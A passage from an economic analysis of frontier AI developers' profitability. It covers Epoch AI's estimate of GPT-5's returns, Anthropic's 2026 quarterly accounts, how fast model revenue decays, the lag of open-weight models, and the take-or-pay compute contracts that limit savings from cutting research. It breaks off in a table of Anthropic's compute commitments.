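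A model can also fail to pay for itself because a better one replaces it too soon. Its return depends on how much it earns each month after serving costs and how many months it stays on sale. Dubach worries that open-weight models could match a $10 billion model within six months, before it has recovered its cost. With the payback period of nine to twelve months that Collison suggested to Amodei, a model would earn an excellent return if it sold for three years but make a large loss if it sold for only six months.

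### Epoch AI's study of GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues, with the newsletter Exponential View, tested the per-model claim on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so they counted everything it sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, including GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o. This period ran from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 to GPT-5.2's release on 11 December. They treated GPT-5.2 as a new model because its training data ran to a later date and it apparently had a new architecture.

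| Item | Billions of dollars | How they inferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 | Monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by December |
| Serving all users | −4.3 | A 33% margin implies $8.8 billion for 2025, of which they took the period's share of revenue, plus $0.2 billion for other equipment |
| Staff who run the products | −1.2 | 40% of pay for about 3,500 people, including their part of $6 billion in shares |
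| Sales and marketing | −0.5 | A reported $0.3 billion for 2024, raised in line with revenue |
| Legal, offices and administration | −0.2 | 2024 spending, multiplied by between 1.6 and 2 |
| Result before research | −0.1 | |

They then repeatedly drew each input at random from a range of plausible values to see how much the results could vary. The gross margin was 30%, with a 90% interval from 25% to 45%. The margin before research was −5%, with an interval from −30% to 10%. Neither margin includes Microsoft's revenue share, which at 20% would have cost another $1.2 billion.

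The serving estimate assumes that serving costs stayed in proportion to revenue throughout 2025, which may overstate those costs for the later months. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's margin on paying users, counting only the compute to serve them, rose from 52% at the end of 2024 to 70% in October 2025. Unless free use grew quickly, OpenAI's overall serving margin was probably higher in GPT-5's months than the average for the year.

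Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research in 2025: $8.3 billion on research compute, $4.6 billion on staff, $1 billion on data and about $1 billion on other computing and offices. For GPT-5's development cost, they counted all the research spending between the release of o3 on 16 April and the release of GPT-5, which they put at 35% of the year's total, or $5.3 billion.

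GPT-5 therefore cost about $5 billion to develop and earned about $2 billion after serving costs. Even at the highest gross margin in the range, it would have earned only $2.7 billion. It would have needed a gross margin of 87% to break even, because its revenue was not much higher than its development cost.

At the rate it was earning, GPT-5 would have paid for itself in about a year, roughly the payback period Collison had suggested, but it was the flagship for only four months.

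### What the March revision changed

Sevilla and colleagues published the study on 28 January 2026 and revised it on 6 March, after receiving new information and comments from people familiar with the matter. They raised their estimate for serving and lowered their estimate for marketing.

The marketing change avoids counting free users' compute twice, once in serving and once in the $2 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on marketing in the first half of 2025. At that rate, marketing would have cost about $1.4 billion over GPT-5's four months, compared with $0.5 billion in the revised study.

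The two changes move the margin before research in opposite directions, but only the higher serving cost affects the gross margin. The revision made the per-model claim look weaker, and articles that rely on the January version overstate GPT-5's gross profit.

### Checking the study against the audited accounts

OpenAI's audited figures, which became public three months after the revision, provide a check on it. The study's revenue figure for the year matches the audited one almost exactly, but its figure for research spending, about $15 billion, is well below the audited $19.18 billion.

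However, the 35% share looks too high. If research spending grew 2.3-fold over the year, as the study assumes, only about 29% of the year's total fell between 16 April and 7 August. That is $4.3 billion of the study's total. The same calculation on the audited expense, which grew slightly faster, gives $5.5 billion. The lower share and the higher audited expense nearly cancel out, so the estimate of about $5 billion still holds.

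Serving costs are harder to compare. In a discussion on the newsletter Obsolete, one participant argued that OpenAI's leaked cost of revenue was in line with Epoch AI's estimates. Another replied that OpenAI was probably booking some of its serving costs as marketing. The totals are fairly close, at $7.5 billion and $8.8 billion, but probably by coincidence, since the two figures seem to cover different costs.

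The next table therefore uses three margins. It also shows a second way of matching research to sales, based on the one-year delay in Amodei's example, by comparing OpenAI's gross profit for all of 2025 with its research expense for 2024.

| Costs deducted from revenue | GPT-5's four months: gross profit, billions of dollars | Return on $5.5 billion of research | All of 2025: gross profit, billions of dollars | Return on 2024's $7.81 billion of research |
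|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for all users | 1.8 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Cost of revenue in the audited accounts | 2.6 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| Compute for paying users only | 4.3 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 1.1 |

Only one of the six returns is above 1. To get it, we have to ignore the cost of free users, Microsoft's share and all marketing, and charge the 2025 models with research from a year when OpenAI spent less than half as much on research. If we deduct marketing and administration as well, the return for 2025 is negative, because OpenAI lost money that year even before research costs.

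### Later versions and longer windows

One objection to the study is that GPT-5's research kept generating profit after December, because OpenAI built later versions on it. When Sevilla and colleagues included GPT-5.2, they estimated that its first three months brought in another $2 billion of gross profit, for a total of about $4 billion since August. But they assumed that GPT-5.2 took at least two more months of research, which raised the development cost to over $7 billion. They thought the GPT-5 family might break even with three more months of sales.

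Later revenue figures allow a rough check. Sacra puts OpenAI's revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second. At a 33% gross margin, OpenAI's gross profit from GPT-5's release to the end of June 2026 comes to about $6.3 billion, still a little short of $7 billion. Some of that profit came from newer models, since OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 by the spring, and the $7 billion leaves out those models' development costs.

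Counting more versions therefore adds revenue but also research costs. The result becomes more favorable only if later versions cost little to develop compared with what they earn. That could happen if most of the cost lies in the first model of a family, but GPT-5.2 reportedly came from an emergency effort to answer competitors, which sounds expensive.

Another reply is that any short window is misleading when a company is growing fast. The table above supports this up to a point, since returns are higher in the one-year comparison than in the four-month one. When research spending more than doubles every year, using an earlier period always gives a lower cost for the model. The right delay is the average time between paying for research and earning money from it. For GPT-5 this was probably more than four months, since some of the work began well before April 2025, but a full year seems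 long for a product that OpenAI replaced so quickly.

Growth also explains less of OpenAI's losses than Amodei's argument implies. Research spending grew about 1.35-fold from one four-month period to the next. With a return of 0.33, the formula gives a loss of $1.02 for each dollar of earlier research. If OpenAI had held its research spending level and sold just as much, the loss would have been $0.67, about two-thirds as large.

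### Early losses as a way to win customers

Sevilla and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment. A model that loses money can still attract customers and help the company raise funds for a successor that earns more. They compare OpenAI with Uber, which built up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023.

Based on the audited research expense, GPT-5 fell about $3.7 billion short of its development cost. OpenAI's monthly revenue rose by about $0.7 billion between July and December 2025. If GPT-5 caused all of that rise, the new business brings in about $0.23 billion a month after serving costs, and OpenAI would have to keep those customers for another 16 months to make up the shortfall. Business customers with contracts and software built around the model could quite possibly stay that long. People who can switch to Claude or Google's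 Gemini in a minute are less certain to stay, and OpenAI has to keep paying for new models to hold on to them.

The study also lists ways OpenAI could earn more from its existing users. Advertising might add $2 billion to $15 billion a year, with the lower estimate based on OpenAI's projection for 2026. By August 2026, according to Sacra, advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year, half the lower estimate.

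Sevilla and colleagues also argue that gross margin is a better guide to long-run profit than the margin after marketing, because marketing spending usually grows more slowly than revenue. OpenAI doesn't fit that pattern yet. Its marketing expense grew faster than its revenue in 2025, although compute for free users may explain much of the difference.

### Anthropic's models in 2026

In early 2026, Sevilla and colleagues thought other developers were plausibly in a similar position to OpenAI. Anthropic's later accounts look quite different. They don't give earnings or development costs for individual models, but they can be used to test all of its models together.

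The next table compares each quarter's result, excluding research compute, with the previous quarter's spending on research compute. It assumes that research took two-thirds of the compute bill in every quarter, though Downing reported that share only for the first half of 2026. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter of 2026 | Research compute in the previous quarter | Result before research compute | Return (r) | Growth in research compute (g) | Operating result |
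|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.97 | 0.59 | 0.3 | 1.15 | −1.67 |
| Second | 2.26 | 4.68 | 2.1 | 1.64 | +0.97 |
| Third | 3.71 | 6.00 | 1.6 | 1.77 | −0.57 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic was in the position Amodei describes in the third quarter. Its models earned $1.60 for each dollar of earlier research compute, after paying for serving, marketing, cloud partners and all staff. Anthropic still made a loss because, for each of those earlier dollars, it spent $1.77 on the next round. Without the $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, the models would have earned about $2.20, enough for a profit.

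The result depends on the share of Anthropic's compute that went to research, which nobody outside the company knows for the third quarter. If research took two-thirds of compute in the second quarter, the third-quarter return stays above 1 as long as research took at least 43% in the third. The treatment of researchers' pay matters less. The table deducts their current pay from earnings and leaves their earlier pay out of development costs. Treating their pay as a development cost instead would bring a return above 1 closer to 1, but would push it below 1 only if their pay had fallen.

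One quarter is the shortest delay these accounts allow, and a longer one would raise the third-quarter return, for the same reason as with OpenAI. But the good returns come from only two quarters, and sales grew very fast in both. Over all three quarters, the return was about 1.4.

This return differs from the "compute efficiency" ratio in Anthropic's filing, which is the company's revenue divided by its compute and infrastructure expense. Tully reports that the ratio rose from 0.69 in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and Sacra puts it at 1.72 for the third. The ratio uses the current quarter's compute, most of which went to models that customers couldn't yet buy, and it leaves out every other cost. A ratio of 2.08 therefore doesn't mean that a model earned twice what it cost, as Amodei's model does.

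Company-wide totals also cannot confirm Amodei's stronger statement that every model makes a profit. Anthropic sells several models at once, and profits from one very successful model could have covered losses on others.

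## Whether a frontier developer could stop spending on research

Two of the executives' remarks make claims that past accounts don't cover. Altman said at the 2025 dinner that OpenAI could probably run at a profit and stay ahead if it had to, and Amodei said that a company that stopped investing in its next model would probably still have a viable business. Whether they are right depends on what customers would do once the research stopped. If many would leave for better or cheaper models, the company needs some of its research to keep its existing revenue, and adding back all of the research spending overstates its profit.

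### Research that keeps present revenue

Maintenance research is the research spending that a company needs to keep its present revenue from falling. The rest is research for growth. Investors have long made the same distinction for factories and equipment. In his 1986 letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders, Warren Buffett proposed deducting from a company's earnings whatever it must spend to hold its competitive position and sales volume. For an AI developer, the calculation can take two forms:

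Profit after maintenance research = result before research − maintenance research

Profit after maintenance research = operating result + research for growth

The second form is useful when a company is close to breaking even. Anthropic had an operating loss of $0.57 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If research took two-thirds of its compute, or about $6.6 billion, Anthropic made a profit after maintenance research if at least 9% of that was for growth. OpenAI was unprofitable in 2025 however its research is split between maintenance and growth, because it lost $1.74 billion even before research.

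No developer reports how much of its research spending maintains existing earnings and how much goes toward growth, and a single training run can do both. GPT-5, for example, gave existing subscribers a reason to stay and also brought in new ones. An outsider can only estimate maintenance spending from how fast earnings would fall without research and how much research it takes to replace the lost earnings.

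The invented company from the first section earns 6 a year after serving costs, has other costs of 1 and spends 6 on research. The next table shows its profit after maintenance research if each dollar of research adds either $1.50 or $0.75 of new annual earnings by the end of the year.

| Without research, earnings halve every | Earnings lost in a year | Maintenance research at $1.50 | Profit after it | Maintenance research at $0.75 | Profit after it |
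|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| Year | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Three years | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The result before research is 5 in every case. In the top right corner, all of the research is maintenance, so the reported loss of 1 is the right measure of the business. In the bottom row, most of the 5 is real profit.

### What a company collects after it stops

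Suppose the same company stops all research and sells its existing models until the earnings from them no longer cover its overheads of 1 a year. Investors call this harvesting a business. If earnings start at 6 a year and halve every *h* years, they fall to 1 after about 2.58*h* years, and the company closes.

Total collected = *h* × (5 / ln 2 − log₂ 6) ≈ 4.63 × *h*

| Earnings halve every | Company closes after | Total collected |
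|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.3 years | 2.3 |
| Year | 2.6 years | 4.6 |
| Two years | 5.2 years | 9.3 |
| Three years | 7.8 years | 13.9 |

In every row of the table, an executive could say that the company has a hidden profit of 5 a year. An investor who took that literally and paid ten times the yearly profit would pay 50 for a business that returns at most about 14 in this table. If earnings halve in less than about 13 months, the company never collects one full year's worth of its hidden profit.

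Cutting overheads as sales shrink would help. If overheads stayed at a sixth of earnings, the company would collect 3.6 in the fast case and 21.6 in the slow one. But both calculations assume that research costs end on the first day, which compute contracts may prevent.

Earnings can also fall even if no customers leave. The company has revenue of 10 and serving costs of 4. If a rival forced it to halve its prices, its revenue would fall to 5 and its earnings to 1, just enough to cover overheads. A company with an 85% serving margin would be better protected, but halving its prices would still remove 59% of its earnings.

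### How quickly older models lose sales

Lorica attributes more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to models released during the six months before September, which is the most striking evidence on decay. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, describes the figure as the share of current revenue that comes from models six months old or less. Lorica sorts models by release date and Azhar by age, so a model released in March might count as new in one version and old in the other.

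Either way, most of the 80% reflects Anthropic's growth, so the figure doesn't mean that a model loses four-fifths of its sales in six months. Anthropic's revenue was 3.6 times as high in the third quarter as in the first. Suppose the "older" models are the ones it was already selling in the first quarter, when revenue was $4.73 billion. If they had kept all of those sales, newer models would still have made up 72% of third-quarter revenue.

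The same figures give a rough rate of decline for older models' sales. These models brought in less than 20% of $16.96 billion, or at most $3.4 billion, so their quarterly sales fell by at least 28% in half a year, a rate that would halve sales about once a year. The decline was smaller if some of the first quarter's revenue came from a March release that Anthropic counted as new, and larger if the new models' share was well above 80%.

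This also measures how fast models lose sales, not how fast Anthropic loses customers. Many customers moved from one Claude model to the next. Without a new Claude model, some of them would have kept using the old one, because changing supplier takes more work than choosing a newer model from the same supplier. Anthropic might then lose customers slowly at first and faster as rivals' models got further ahead, unlike the steady halving in the harvest example.

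### Anthropic's weaker quarter

Anthropic's third quarter is closer to a test of what happens when a developer's models fall behind. Revenue growth slowed to 47% from about 144% in the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to competitors'. By his account, users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, the company's Fable model had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer.

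Rivals were cutting prices too. Sacra notes that in one week of August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Claude Opus 5 ninth by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. Ranking by tokens favours cheap models, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI earned more there.

Anthropic's price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown. Some slowing was likely anyway, since few companies can more than double their sales every quarter.

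Sales rose by $5.4 billion in the quarter while customers were complaining about the models, and Sacra estimates that annualised revenue went from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. A developer can apparently have a few poor months without losing its business. But Anthropic was spending heavily on research throughout, and customers could expect a better Claude soon. A developer that had announced an end to research couldn't offer them that prospect.

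### The lag of open-weight models

A developer that stops research also has to worry about open-weight models, which anyone can host. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long these models take to catch up with closed ones. He used a progress index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. For each major open-weight release, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

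| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so "about three months" is the lag on one date, and the lag ranges from roughly two to six months.

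Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that stopped research while it still had a better, unreleased model could release that model later and keep earning from its past research a little longer.

Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On a different Artificial Analysis index, Kimi scored 55 and Opus scored 58. Anthropic's cheaper model, Sonnet 5.5, costs the same as Kimi.

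In the extreme case, customers treat models with equal scores as equal products. The invented company then keeps its full profit of 5 a year only until an open-weight model matches its own. After that, it has to halve its prices, which leaves no profit once overheads are paid. It earns 1.25 in total if the lag is three months and 2.5 if it is six.

Customers probably don't treat them as equal. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall on Agent Arena. This ranking uses more than 17,500 sessions in which people gave the model long tasks of their own. It estimates how much better each model does than the average, based on signs such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands. The result suggests that the lag in everyday work is longer than the lag in test scores,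 though thirteenth place can't be converted into months because a list can include several versions of one model.

Open-weight models are already good enough for some customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They report that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. The figures come from different months, and total demand was rising quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew during the same summer, so hosts were not simply taking its customers.

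### Cheaper ways to keep up

A developer could cut research spending without ending it, for example by refining an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro this way, according to 问舟. It started from K3, released in July, added a large round of reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields and changed part of the design to make long texts cheaper to process. On Agent Arena, K3 had done 0.9% better than the average model, and K3.1 Pro did 5.1% better. Three months of refinement produced a noticeable improvement, but it is hard to say how much a developer would save this way without knowing what the work cost.

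A developer that gave up frontier research could also build on someone else's open-weight model. Sacra notes that Composer 2.5, a model from the coding tool Cursor, is based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The developer would never fall far behind the best open-weight model, but it would compete with every other company using the same model and would need something else to justify a higher price.

### What economic theory predicts

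The Cournot model that Amodei used to defend future profits treats the quality of each company's product as fixed. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton added an earlier stage in which companies decide how much to spend on quality. He called this spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is sunk because a company can't recover it by leaving the market, and endogenous because competition determines its size.

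In a simple version, *N* equally good developers share a market in which customers spend *S*. Each earns *S/N*² after serving costs. Improving quality becomes more expensive as quality rises, with research cost proportional to quality raised to the power γ. When no developer can gain by changing its research budget:

Research as a share of earnings after serving = 2(*N* − 1)² / (γ*N*)

The share of revenue that developers spend on research does not depend on the size of the market, *S*. If customers spend twice as much, every developer earns twice as much and spends twice as much on research.

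| Number of developers | Share of earnings spent on research if γ = 4.5 | Share if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 3 | 59% | 267% |
| 4 | 100% | 450% |

With γ at 4.5, a model worth twice as much to customers costs about 23 times as much to develop, and the market can support four developers. With γ at 1, such a model costs only twice as much, which is close to Amodei's drug-company example, where a model's value rises about as fast as spending. Large research budgets are then so effective at winning customers that only two developers can break even, and they spend everything they earn on research. Amodei expects three or four profitable companies, which fits better with steeply rising costs of improvement.

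Economists also model research as a race for a prize. In one standard model, which follows Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With *N* equal competitors and a prize of *V*, each spends *V*(*N* − 1)/*N*² and has an expected profit of *V/N*². If four developers compete for a prize of 16, each spends 3 and has an expected profit of 1. If one developer halves its spending while the others still spend 3, its expected profit falls to about 0.8. If it stops spending, its expected profit falls to zero.

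In Sutton's model, similar companies share the market, and new ones enter until profits after research are thin. In the race model, the winner makes 13 and the other three lose 3 each, so one company can report excellent results while the industry as a whole makes little. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results have differed enough to resemble a race, but the leader has changed too often for a few quarters to show which model fits better. In both models, profit on serving pays for the research, and stopping the research ends that profit, at once in the race and more gradually if customers are slow to switch.

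### What might hold customers in place

The main argument against a fast decline is that changing suppliers is expensive. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) says that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to 12 months but that switching costs last. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which companies have built into their software testing, release and compliance processes. If earnings decayed as fast as benchmark leads, the harvest would bring in between 2.3 and 4.6, but PitchBook argues that they would decay much more slowly.

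Evidence on whether customers switch developers is mixed. Sacra writes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which model is best at a task. Those companies have already done most of the work needed to switch. Sacra also cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Spellbook's reason was commercial rather than technical, but its move shows that a business built on one developer's models can switch to another's.

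Contracts give Anthropic limited protection against losing revenue. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than two and a half months of sales at the third quarter's pace. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 depended on usage, which can fall without anyone cancelling a contract. Lorica points out that many large customers can cut their spending without waiting for a long-term agreement to end. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue, so losing an average one of those five would reduce revenue by about 5%.

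Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier, including those that had since left, were together spending about nine times as much. The spending lost from departures was therefore small compared with the growth from customers who stayed. But these customers had started by spending little, and they received several better models during the year, so the figure can't show how many would have stayed with last year's models.

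Distribution probably matters most for consumers. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and many who use it out of habit may never compare it with anything else. Most of them pay nothing, however, so their habit is worth less to OpenAI than the number of users implies. Distribution can also work against a developer that stops research, because Google can put its Gemini models into Search, Android and Chrome, where people will come across them without looking for an alternative. Google can also fund research from its other businesses, so it can keep improving its models for longer than a developer that relies only on model sales.

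### Research as a shrinking share of revenue

Another reply is that a company needn't stop research if its revenue grows faster than its research costs. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand customers use it or a million. OpenAI's research expense fell from 211% of revenue in 2024 to 147% in 2025. At Anthropic, if research took two-thirds of compute throughout, spending on research compute fell from 48% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 32% in the second, then rose to 39% in the third.

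Suppose the invented company spends 4 on maintenance research, which leaves a profit of 1. If sales, serving costs and overheads all quadruple while maintenance research stays at 4, profit rises to 16. But if rivals respond to the larger market by quadrupling their research, and the company has to match them, maintenance research rises to 16 and profit is only 4, the same share of revenue as before.

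Sutton's model predicts the second outcome. It assumes that developers can always buy more quality and that customers will pay for it. If models became good enough for most work, extra research would win fewer customers and the first outcome would be more likely. The popularity of cheaper models is some evidence of this, but customers' rapid move to Anthropic's newest releases is evidence against it.

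Automating research could change how much developers need to spend on it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Rijo reports that, in the amended filing, Anthropic adds that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Cheaper research would lower a single developer's maintenance costs, but if every developer had it, models would also go out of date faster, and each developer might end up spending as much as before.

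### A slowdown shared by all developers

Everything so far assumes that one developer stops while the others continue. If investors stopped funding all of them at once, today's models would remain the best available, and their owners could keep selling them. A funding collapse would therefore damage a developer's existing revenue less than stopping alone would.

Stopping research wouldn't protect prices, because rivals could catch up, an objection Patel raised with Amodei. Hosts could also keep selling existing open-weight models. With no better model to move to, customers would have more reason to look for the cheapest one that does the job.

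A partial slowdown benefits the developers more clearly. In the race with a prize of 16, if all four cut their research spending from 3 to 1.5, each still has a one-in-four chance of winning, and its expected profit rises from 1 to 2.5. But any one of them could then raise its expected profit to 3.5 by breaking the agreement and spending about 4 while the others spent 1.5. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, in which Anthropic supports pacing frontier development across the industry but won't do most of it alone.

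An agreement among competitors to do less research also raises legal problems. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace of AI development. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety. The leaders said their aim was safety, but a joint cut in research could raise profits whatever the motive, and customers would wait longer for better models.

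The suit names only American companies. Moonshot and other Chinese developers could keep improving their models during an American slowdown. By Raschka's measure, their best open-weight model would catch up with the closed models ahead of it in about three months if those stopped improving. An American agreement might save its members a good deal of research spending for a few months, but to protect their prices for longer, it would have to include the developers who give their models away.

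## Compute contracts and how much cash a research cut would save

Adding research spending back to a past operating result does not cancel the contracts behind that spending. Developers order most of their compute a year or more before they use it, often under take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay whether or not they use the capacity. A developer that stopped training tomorrow would still owe most of the money for the chips.

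### Payments that don't depend on use

Anthropic, for example, has contracts with three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum that Anthropic must spend under each.

| Supplier | Minimum, billions of dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 |
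| Total | 276.2 | |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), it can end its contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, and it can drop some blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Stopping model training would not give it the right to end any of these contracts.

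By Sean's arithmetic, the minimums average about $34 billion a year over the contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's total spending on compute was running at about $39 billion a year. If a third of that went to serving, its customers needed about $13 billion of compute a year. Without research, Anthropic would still owe these three suppliers over $20 billion a year more than it needs to spend to serve its present customers. The payments will probably start below the average and rise, because the suppliers deliver capacity in stages. Growing sales could also use some of the surplus compute.

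### What a developer can do with the freed chips

The same chips can usually train models or serve them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns its work to four families of chips across several cloud companies. Moving chips from training to serving is easier than the reverse, because a large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them.

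A developer that stopped research could therefore use the freed chips to serve more customers, if there were enough demand. Anthropic writes in its filing that demand has consistently exceeded its compute, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), so some of its research chips could probably earn money at once. But if research takes two-thirds of its compute, Anthropic would have to triple the amount of serving it sells to use all the freed chips, with models that were falling behind.

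It could also resell the capacity. SpaceX built two data centres for its own AI unit, xAI, and then agreed to rent capacity in them to a competitor, Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to askhoma.pages.dev's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. In the summer of 2026, when short-term capacity cost more than long-term capacity, a developer with spare capacity might have resold it at a profit. The price would fall if several developers stopped research at the same time. A developer also needs the right to resell. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has that right, because it had not filed its contracts for compute from the three cloud companies, according to Strauss and O'Reilly.

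Some contracts are easier to leave. Either side could end the original SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. If that term still applies, giving notice would save Anthropic about $11 billion in the first year.

The cash saving is therefore the payments the developer can cancel plus whatever it earns by reselling or using the remaining capacity. Suppose a developer spends 50 a year on research compute. If it can cancel contracts worth 10 and resell half of the remaining capacity at 60% of what it pays, it saves 10 + 12 = 22 in cash. An executive who excludes research compute when calculating profit takes all 50 out of costs.

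### Errors in forecasting demand

Fixed contracts also affect how much profit a developer makes in a given year. The next table uses the example Amodei gave Patel, in which $100 billion of compute is planned half for serving and half for research. It varies demand while keeping the compute bill fixed. Amounts are in billions of dollars, before salaries and other costs.

| Demand | Revenue | Compute for serving | Compute left for research | Profit | Result before research |
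|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below plan | 60 | 20 | 80 | −40 | 40 |
| Below plan | 90 | 30 | 70 | −10 | 60 |
| As planned | 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Above plan | 210 | 70 | 30 | 110 | 140 |

Every dollar of unexpected revenue adds a dollar of profit, because the developer has already committed to pay for the chips. Research gets whatever capacity is left, so it gets the most when sales are lower than expected. This is why Amodei links profits to underestimating demand and losses to overestimating it.

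In the row with demand below plan, stopping the research would leave 70% of the chips idle, and the company would still lose $10 billion unless it could cancel or resell capacity. Even so, an executive could say that the company would earn $60 billion without research.

The profit disappears if revenue is a third below plan, which is a small error for a company growing this fast. If sales grow tenfold a year, a delay of just over two months causes that shortfall. The delay needed is about four and a half months if sales triple each year, and seven months if they double. Developers have to order compute long before they can forecast revenue that precisely.

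Patel reasonably objected that the developer in the example chooses to spend half on research, and that if research is so valuable, it should raise that share and accept a loss. Amodei answered that returns diminish. Once a developer spends $50 billion a year on training, another $20 billion improves the model only a little, so the developer might do better to spend that money on serving or engineers.

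OpenAI's 2025 loss is harder to explain as a forecasting error, because its revenue beat its target. The company had evidently planned to spend much more than it earned. Amodei's argument applies to a developer whose revenue would cover its compute if its forecast were right, which wasn't true of OpenAI.

His example also assumes that a developer with unexpectedly high demand takes chips from research, though it could rent more instead. In the bottom row, keeping research at 50 would require another 20 of capacity. If short-term capacity cost twice the usual price, the developer would pay an extra $40 billion, and its profit would be $70 billion instead of $110 billion.

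### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

Anthropic did rent more compute. It attributes its $567 million operating loss mainly to the $5.0 billion of short-term compute and the $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, according to its amended filing, which Rijo quotes.

Revenue rose by $5.4 billion (47%) from the previous quarter, while compute costs rose by $4.3 billion (77%) and all other costs by $2.6 billion. The donation charge, which was unrelated to running or developing models, was larger than the $1.5 billion fall in the operating result. Excluding that charge, Anthropic's operating margin was about 8.4% in both quarters, assuming the second quarter included no such charge.

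Compute rose as a share of revenue and would have pushed the margin down if other costs hadn't grown slowly. If compute had stayed at the second quarter's 48% of revenue, it would have cost $1.7 billion less, enough alone to turn the loss into a profit. Anthropic doesn't say how much more it paid for the short-term capacity. If the long-term price was only about 11% lower, buying the $5.0 billion of capacity at that price would have brought Anthropic to break-even, even with the donation charge.

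The SpaceX contract may be a large part of the short-term bill. It costs $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, and Anthropic might count it as short-term because it can be ended with 90 days' notice.

The quarter only partly fits Amodei's argument. Anthropic seems to have ordered too little long-term capacity, which in his example leaves less for research and raises profit. It bought expensive capacity instead, so underestimating its needs reduced its profit. It may also have later made the opposite mistake by renting chips in early summer for growth that then slowed. Figures on how many of the chips were in use would help distinguish the two explanations.

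### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

Newspapers and analysts have published at least six totals for Anthropic's compute commitments. The two most recent come directly from its filings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the later one.

| Total, billions of dollars | Date in 2026 | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| 517 or 518 | From early September | Compute deals, before some of the autumn contracts |
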